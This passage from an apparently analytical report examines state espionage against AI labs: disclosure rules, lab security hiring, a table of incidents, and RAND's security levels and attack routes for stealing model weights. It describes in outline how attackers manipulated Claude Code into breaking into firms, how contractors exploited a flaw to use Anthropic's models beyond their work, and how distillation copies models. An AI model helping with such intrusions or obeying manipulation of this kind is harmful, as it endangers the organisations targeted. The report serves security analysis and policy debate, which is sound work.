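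| Rule | Stolen weights | Stolen algorithmic secrets | Failed attempt | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule, for listed companies | Yes, if material | Yes, if material and taken through the company's systems | Almost never | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Only if someone dies or is injured | No | No | A state office, which publishes anonymized summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Apparently the same as California | No | No | State officials |
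| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed the code | Perhaps, if the breach is serious | Probably not | The AI Office |
| White House accord | No publicly known duty | No publicly known duty | No publicly known duty | Perhaps an auditor |

### If the 2023 breach happened now

If the forum breach happened today, California's law would not require OpenAI to report it, because the intruder did not get the weights and nobody was hurt. New York's probably would not either. The European code would require a report if the breach was serious. OpenAI could argue that it was not, since the models were untouched, but the AI Office might reply that exposing design details of a leading lab's newest technology is serious enough. Even if OpenAI lost that argument, it would only have to write a confidential report.

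The SEC rule is the only one that could force OpenAI to tell the public. Even if it had already been in force in 2023, it would not have applied, because OpenAI was a private company. If OpenAI had been publicly traded, its executives would have had to decide whether the stolen details were material. Their stated reasons in 2023 for keeping quiet would not have settled this, since investors can care about lost technology regardless of who took it. But the executives would have made the first decision themselves, and few outsiders could have challenged it.

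SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report that they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific danger of catastrophe. This could matter to someone in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position, though a general memo about weak security might not qualify.

If the same thing happened at a private lab today, the public would probably still learn of it only if someone told a reporter.

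### What companies choose to tell

AI companies voluntarily publish a lot about hackers, but most of it is about misuse of their products. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude. None of the seven kinds of harm it lists is a break-in at Anthropic. The company chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the report doesn't show how common state misuse is.

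OpenAI's report on SweetSpecter is unusual because it describes an attempted cyberattack on the company's own staff. OpenAI's defenses stopped the attack. Companies have much less reason to write about attacks that succeed, so voluntary reports probably make attackers look less successful than they are.

Publishing can be good for business as well as for safety. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* pointed out that when hackers choose Claude over a Chinese model like DeepSeek, they draw attention to Anthropic's lead. It also credited Anthropic with publishing findings about its models that other companies often try to conceal. Both points seem fair. But publishing the most can also make a company look like the most targeted, and make a rival that publishes nothing look safe by comparison.

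The false job applications at Anthropic are the only known incident at a leading AI lab revealed by a legal disclosure document. The others became public through prosecutors, security firms, newspapers or voluntary company disclosures. Each of these sources misses different things. Prosecutors usually need a suspect they can identify and preferably arrest, email security firms can detect phishing but not a hidden microphone, and reporters need someone willing to talk. None of these sources would reveal a foreign intelligence service that got into a lab and stayed hidden.

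### Reading Anthropic's filing

A company must describe the risks to its business before selling shares to the public. Anthropic gave the first version of its description in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic called model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It also said that third parties had tried to copy or distill its models, including through systematic queries.

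The filing attributed one operation to a state with "high confidence". Anthropic said that in September 2025 it found that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies around the world. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Nothing in the accusation suggests that the hackers were after Anthropic's own secrets.

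An amended version followed on November 2. Besides the sentence on false applicants, Constantin reported a warning that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they join the company. That fear is reasonable, but the warning includes no claim that this has happened.

Lawyers write these passages cautiously because investors can sue over a misleading one. The easiest protection is to list every conceivable risk, so a mention of state espionage proves little. The SEC doesn't check whether the risks are real, and the filing's cover states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy.

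The tense of each sentence is more informative. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet had misled them by presenting security failures as only possible when it already knew of a serious one. If Anthropic had known of a major theft of its weights, describing such theft only as a danger would have been legally risky. The filing is therefore mild evidence that Anthropic knew of no such theft in November 2026, but it doesn't show whether there were thefts Anthropic had not noticed.

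### Changes at OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly restricted what its staff could see. Under a system called "tenting", only people assigned to a project could discuss it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees in shared offices had to check that a colleague was also assigned to the project before talking about it. The company also kept some of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, used fingerprint scans at the doors of some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless they had been approved.

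OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese company it had accused of distilling its models, released R1 in January 2025. The measures would do little against distillation, but they would have helped against the 2023 intruder, who found discussions of OpenAI's newest technology in one place.

The company has since applied the same idea to its buildings. Constantin, citing a November 2026 Financial Times report, described "tented spaces" and turnstiles, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules. Despite the tighter controls of 2025, there was a recorder in a room used by executives in September 2026.

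OpenAI has also brought in people with backgrounds in intelligence and counterintelligence. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined its board in 2024. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became head of corporate security in August 2025. The company has also recruited from the CIA.

OpenAI's job advertisements for insider-risk investigators have also become more demanding, according to a comparison of two by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). In early 2024 the company asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000 a year. It now wants a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who can search for threats among employees, suppliers and outside attackers. The pay is $230,400 to $500,000 a year plus shares.

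### Anthropic's published limits, and Meta's closed building

Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director who has argued that American agencies should pass foreign companies' secrets to American firms. Anthropic could benefit from such a policy, though Cohen's argument may have nothing to do with the company. Anthropic has also recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk.

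Unusually, Anthropic has also published which attackers it was not trying to stop. In May 2025 it adopted a security standard called ASL-3 for its Claude Opus 4 model. The standard was meant to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, and most employees. It was not meant to stop state programs that specifically target Anthropic with new techniques or by compromising its staff, or employees who could access the systems that process the weights.

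Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights are so large. If they took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (both hypothetical figures), copying them out would take more than 11 days, giving defenders time to notice. The limit would not prevent the theft of a page of research notes, which would take well under a second to copy.

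An AI lab can be easier to breach through its suppliers. Huxiu reported that in one test, it took 12 hours to reach meeting minutes and salary information through a third-party system connected with Anthropic.

Meta's superintelligence lab is in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This makes theft harder for most of Meta's staff, but not for the researchers inside, whom a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

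### What the spending shows

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22 in a year and that Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to meet the demand.

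AI companies evidently take the threat seriously, since they spend money on security staff that could have gone to researchers or chips. Huxiu reported that Anthropic, in an advertisement for a threat intelligence engineer, described itself as one of the most attractive targets in the world for state hackers and advanced criminal groups. A company may also have good reason to hire because it knows about attempts it has never made public.

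But the same hiring would make sense even if no state had ever attacked these companies. They have grown very quickly and need more security staff of every kind. Investigators who look for spies also look for employees who talk to journalists, and Huxiu mentioned three researchers whom OpenAI fired after a leak investigation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to reassure investors, and both labs want the US government to trust them. Describing the company as a top target for spies in a job advertisement may also attract applicants who want to catch spies.

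Companies also react to news about each other. The recorder at OpenAI and the reports about Jensen Huang each involved a single company, but they could have led every large lab to hire more investigators. If so, counting the new jobs as further evidence of attacks would mean counting the same two incidents twice.

The effort has not yet made the labs safe from governments. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed that level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put both companies below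 level 3. Either rating roughly matches the limits Anthropic set out for itself in 2025. The reviews are evidence that a capable government could probably steal the weights if it tried hard enough, but not that any government has tried.

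## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases in roughly the order they began. The outcome is the furthest step that public evidence supports.

| Date | Target | Method | What the operation sought | Outcome | Who alleges a state link | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | An engineer, Linwei Ding, copied files | Designs for AI supercomputers | Stolen from | US prosecutors, but a judge overturned the espionage verdict | Conviction, for theft only |
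| Early 2023 | OpenAI's staff forum | Break-in, method unknown | Unknown; the intruder took details of new technology | Stolen from | Nobody directly; OpenAI suspected an individual | Anonymous sources and a company statement |
| 2023–25 | Chinese technology companies, some in AI | Flaw in email software (NightEagle) | Emails, source code and backups | Stolen from, but no AI developer has confirmed a loss | Nobody explicitly; QiAnXin places the hackers in North America | Telemetry |
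| May 2024 | OpenAI staff and perhaps other AI experts | Emails carrying a trojan (SweetSpecter) | Probably unpublished information about AI | Targeted; perhaps reached at private addresses | OpenAI, loosely ("China-linked") | Telemetry and a company statement |
| 2024–26 | Claude, ChatGPT and other models | Distillation | The models' abilities | Companies collected answers, not files | US agencies, which allege only likely awareness | Government attribution and company statements |
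| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Floods of traffic and password guessing | Mostly disruption | Targeted; no known entry | Nobody directly; Chinese media stressed American addresses | Telemetry and a company statement |
| By 2025 | Nvidia's chief executive | Close personal relationship | Not public | Reached | Unnamed US officials, who suspect China | Anonymous sources |
| February–July 2026 | AI policy experts | False invitations and a relayed login (TA419) | Microsoft accounts | Reached | Proofpoint ("China-aligned") | Telemetry and two witnesses |
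| Summer and fall 2026 | Palantir employees | Following people and photographing screens | Information about staff, and their data | Reached | US prosecutors, who blame Russia | Criminal charge |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Recorder in a conference room | Conversations | Entered; nobody has shown that a recording got out | Prosecutors describe Saudi ties but have not charged any | Criminal charge |
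| By November 2026 | Anthropic | Job applications under false identities | Unknown | Reached | Nobody publicly | Company statement |

### Technology, policy and people

Ding and the forum intruder took technical information. SweetSpecter probably wanted it too, and NightEagle targeted source code as well as email. The companies behind the distillation campaigns wanted abilities they could put into their own products. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone in these cases tried to copy model weights.

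Only TA419's campaign seems to have been aimed mainly at information about policy. The recorder at OpenAI could have picked up conversations about both technology and policy.

In the Nvidia and Palantir cases and the false job applications, someone was trying to get close to a person or inside a company. Their aims beyond that are less clear. The applicants at Anthropic may only have wanted salaries, and prosecutors say the operation against Palantir was about the war in Ukraine.

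Most of the attempts to get technology began by 2024, while most of the cases about policy or people became public in 2026. Interest may have moved toward policy as export controls tightened, or Chinese companies may have found that distillation gave them enough of the technology. Eleven cases are too few to establish a trend, though, and companies may be finding more cases because they have hired more people to look for spies.

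### Known thefts and suspected states

The forum breach and Ding's copying at Google are the only cases that involve a known theft of an AI developer's confidential material. OpenAI thought the forum intruder was a private individual, and prosecutors failed to prove that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government.

No public case combines strong evidence of theft from an AI developer with strong evidence that a state was behind it. The evidence of state involvement is better for TA419, NightEagle and the man who followed Palantir's employees, but nobody has shown that TA419 gained access to an account, that NightEagle took anything from an AI developer, or that the photographs of Palantir's screens contained a secret.

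This is partly because security firms are better placed to recognize a hacking group, while the victim is better placed to see what was taken. A theft that nobody noticed would not be in the table, so the gap does not show that states usually fail.

### Why so few targets and such ordinary tools?

Each phishing campaign against AI experts had fewer than 10 known targets. By contrast, posts collected by Lightnews (2025) describe other malicious activity that affected nearly half a million users in 11 days of September. The tools were ordinary. SweetSpecter's trojan came from code that anyone could download, TA419 adapted a free tool, and Ding used Apple Notes.

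Careful selection explains the small number of targets well. Few people know what a lab's researchers or a government's advisers know, so writing to thousands would mostly increase the risk of discovery. TA419 also waited until after an initial approach to target policy researchers' accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials*).

The campaigns may also have been small because they were not very important to whoever ordered them. One skilled person could probably have done the visible work behind SweetSpecter's emails in a few weeks for less than $10,000. The man who followed Palantir's employees received $45,000. A government that considered AI labs its most important target would presumably spend far more.

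A state may use simple methods even on a target it cares about, because it has little reason to use up a rare software flaw on someone who might open a malicious attachment. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could get a lab's secrets through deceptive messages, exposed passwords and careless former employees.

Crude operations are more likely to be caught than skilled ones. As an invented example, suppose a spy service runs 10 crude operations and 10 skilled ones, and its victims discover half of the crude ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. On average, about 91% of the known cases would be crude, even though half of the operations were skilled. The actual known cases fit this idea. One alleged agent pursued a woman's car for nearly 30 miles, and somebody left a recorder behind a television.

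The best explanation for there being so few targets is therefore that the attackers chose them carefully. The tools probably look ordinary largely because attacks that use ordinary tools are more likely to be caught. The idea that AI developers were a low priority is most plausible for SweetSpecter, which had many other interests and is not publicly known to have written to OpenAI's staff after May 2024.

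An AI theme alone is poor evidence of interest in AI labs. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude to steal passwords or money, or to install malware. Most of these campaigns presumably use AI brands because many victims will click on them. SweetSpecter and TA419 belong in the table because of who received their emails.

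### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) studied how someone might steal a leading model's weights and what it would take to stop them. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and listed 38 attack routes. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if enough experts considered it likely or said it had happened in secret. A route only has to bring an attacker closer to the weights, so a real operation would usually combine several.

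The study also defined five classes of attacker, with a security level to match each.

| Security level | Attacks it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
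| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 2 is mostly good ordinary practice, such as filtering email and requiring a physical security key for sensitive access. It does not protect against insiders, who RAND said were among the biggest risks for a lab at that level. Level 3 adds an insider-threat program, searches for unauthorized devices where the weights are stored, and limits on how many questions one account can ask a model. At level 4, a lab isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

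Measures from levels 2 and 3 would have made most known operations against American targets harder. For example, a physical security key would probably have defeated TA419's login page. The limit on questions would have helped less, because the distillers spread their questions over tens of thousands of accounts.

RAND estimated that the most capable states could each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class every year. There are few leading AI labs, so a lab could become a target of one without being among a state's top priorities. None of the public cases against an American lab looks like an operation of that class.

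AI may be making these budgets out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) warned that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop, the same report said AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. It described a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws. If amateurs can do what once took a professional team, a lab needs better security to stop them, and a skillful attack is weaker evidence that a state was behind it.

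### Which of RAND's routes have appeared?

RAND sorted its 38 routes into nine groups.

| Group and number of routes | Example | Public case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Using an unknown software flaw | NightEagle, against Chinese companies |
| Compromising logins (4) | Deceiving someone into giving up a password | TA419, against AI policy experts |
| Undermining the access system itself (4) | Breaking its encryption | None known |
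| Going around the main defenses (3) | Finding a less secure copy | None confirmed |
| AI-specific methods (5) | Distillation | Six Chinese companies, according to US agencies |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping | The recorder at OpenAI |
| Physical access (7) | Planting a portable device | The recorder at OpenAI |
| Supply chain (3) | Using a supplier's access | Contractors who misused Anthropic's models |
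| Human intelligence (5) | Placing a job candidate | False applicants at Anthropic |

Seven of the nine groups have a public example, but a state is suspected in only some of them. The supply-chain case has no known connection to a state. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The contractors did not take model weights or customer data, but a foreign intelligence service could have recruited one of the contractors.

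Most of the routes on RAND's list were already in use against other industries. Some were likely to turn up at AI companies too, which makes the list less impressive as a forecast. No public AI case seems to involve the more exotic routes, such as extracting secret data from the signals a computer gives off.

RAND's experts were unsure how feasible the AI-specific methods were. Distillation is one of those methods, and far more activity has since been publicly reported for it than for any other route on the list. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that the six companies allegedly copied, so the alleged copying affected four American developers.

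The experts agreed that insiders were a major risk. Prosecutors had already charged Ding when RAND published its final report, so if prosecutors are right about the recorder at OpenAI, that case is a better test of the warning.

In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article about the findings, study co-author Sella Nevo called it "eminently plausible" that within two years the models would matter greatly for national security. RAND published an interim version of the study in 2023 and the final version in 2024, so the two years ended by about 2026, and by then he was right. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. A state that stole such a discovery might be able to read other countries' secrets, which gives intelligence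 services a new reason to break into a lab.

### Newer assessments of the labs

The newest public assessments, security reviews reported in December 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level. She said this was far below what they would need against a country like China.

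Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic's own August risk report supports the general conclusion. Faisal reports that Anthropic called skilled insiders and state hackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer could meet that standard. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this is better evidence than an outsider's estimate.

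Mehta reported that Rosen said the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Requiring more seems right, since a lab that accepted these delays voluntarily might fall behind a less careful rival.

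All of this is evidence about what a state could do. None of these assessments identifies a state that has broken into either company.

### Has a state stolen a leading model?

As of December 5, 2026, no public report appears to attribute the theft of a leading lab's model weights to a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, and nothing published since seems to have changed that.

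RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, but it did not describe either as theft by a state. The models were a Meta language model, which leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose leak became public in January 2024. These leaks became known because the models were available online, whereas a spy would keep a stolen model secret.

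The lack of a known theft is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 44% if the public would learn of only one in five such thefts, and to about 17% if it would learn of four in five.

The lower chance of discovery is probably more realistic. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. State hackers also often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

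The distillation campaigns are a better reason to doubt that Chinese companies have the weights of the best American models. A company that could run its own copy of Claude would have much less need to buy answers through thousands of false accounts. This is evidence only about those companies, and a government might have stolen a model and kept it for its own use. The companies might also have had a stolen model but wanted abilities from a newer one.

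### Three ways to read the record

One view is that AI labs are already a leading intelligence target and that the worst operations remain hidden. The investor Marc Andreessen went furthest, assuming that American labs were "fully penetrated". Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, was less certain that China had made its greatest effort, but predicted that major secrets would leak. Rosen and Neuberger argue more narrowly that the labs are not ready to defend against a capable state.

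This view is plausible because what the labs hold is valuable, and governments and hackers around the world can see what the models do. Anthropic's September report included misuse of Claude tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That misuse doesn't show theft, since people can use Claude without stealing it. The view is also very hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that no thefts are known because the thieves are skilled. No one has published enough evidence to support Andreessen's version.

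Another view is that states are interested in AI, but that most of their activity is routine espionage that now covers AI along with other subjects. Proofpoint comes closest to arguing this, since it regards TA419's interest in AI as an extension of the group's earlier work on defense and foreign policy. SweetSpecter also had many political targets, and NightEagle targeted chipmakers and the defense industry as well as AI companies.

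The methods support this view too. TA419's emails in the names of Lynne Parker and an Anthropic employee were a new version of an established method, impersonating trusted people. MITRE's *Social Engineering*, an entry in a widely used catalog of hacking techniques, describes several groups that do this. The North Korean group Kimsuky has posed as a think tank employee and a Japanese diplomat, and a group called MirrorFace has posed as a Japanese political party's press office.

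This argument is limited because it relies mostly on evidence about hacking groups that security firms already follow, and those firms are much less likely to detect a recruited employee or a microphone. An espionage service can also consider a subject extremely important and still use the same emails it uses for everything else.

A more skeptical view is that the public evidence is too thin, and too often comes from interested parties, to support either conclusion. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this about all the cases together, but two judges and China's Ministry of Commerce have questioned individual ones. Judge Alex Tse said there was no "spy story" so far in the recorder case, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government, and the ministry called the distillation claims groundless. The ministry is an interested party, so the judges'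 opinions deserve more weight.

The skeptics have a point that the sources have their own interests. Security firms sell protection, intelligence services want support, and AI companies want investors and government help. Even RAND's study relied partly on people with something at stake, since 14 of the 32 people RAND interviewed worked for leading AI companies. RAND had good reason to interview them, because few other people know how these labs work.

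But some of the evidence does not depend on trusting any of these parties. A jury convicted Ding of theft after a trial in which his lawyers could challenge the evidence, and the judge upheld the verdict. Parker and Alex Engler both confirmed that someone was sending emails in Parker's name. These facts establish that people have tried to get information from AI developers and policy experts, and that at least one succeeded. The skeptical view is much stronger on whether governments were responsible.

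Routine espionage seems the best explanation for the hacking cases. It is less convincing for the recorder at OpenAI, which nobody has publicly connected to a wider campaign. States could also be running hidden operations against the labs, since a state could use ordinary phishing to follow American AI policy while a separate, much more careful team tried to steal a model.
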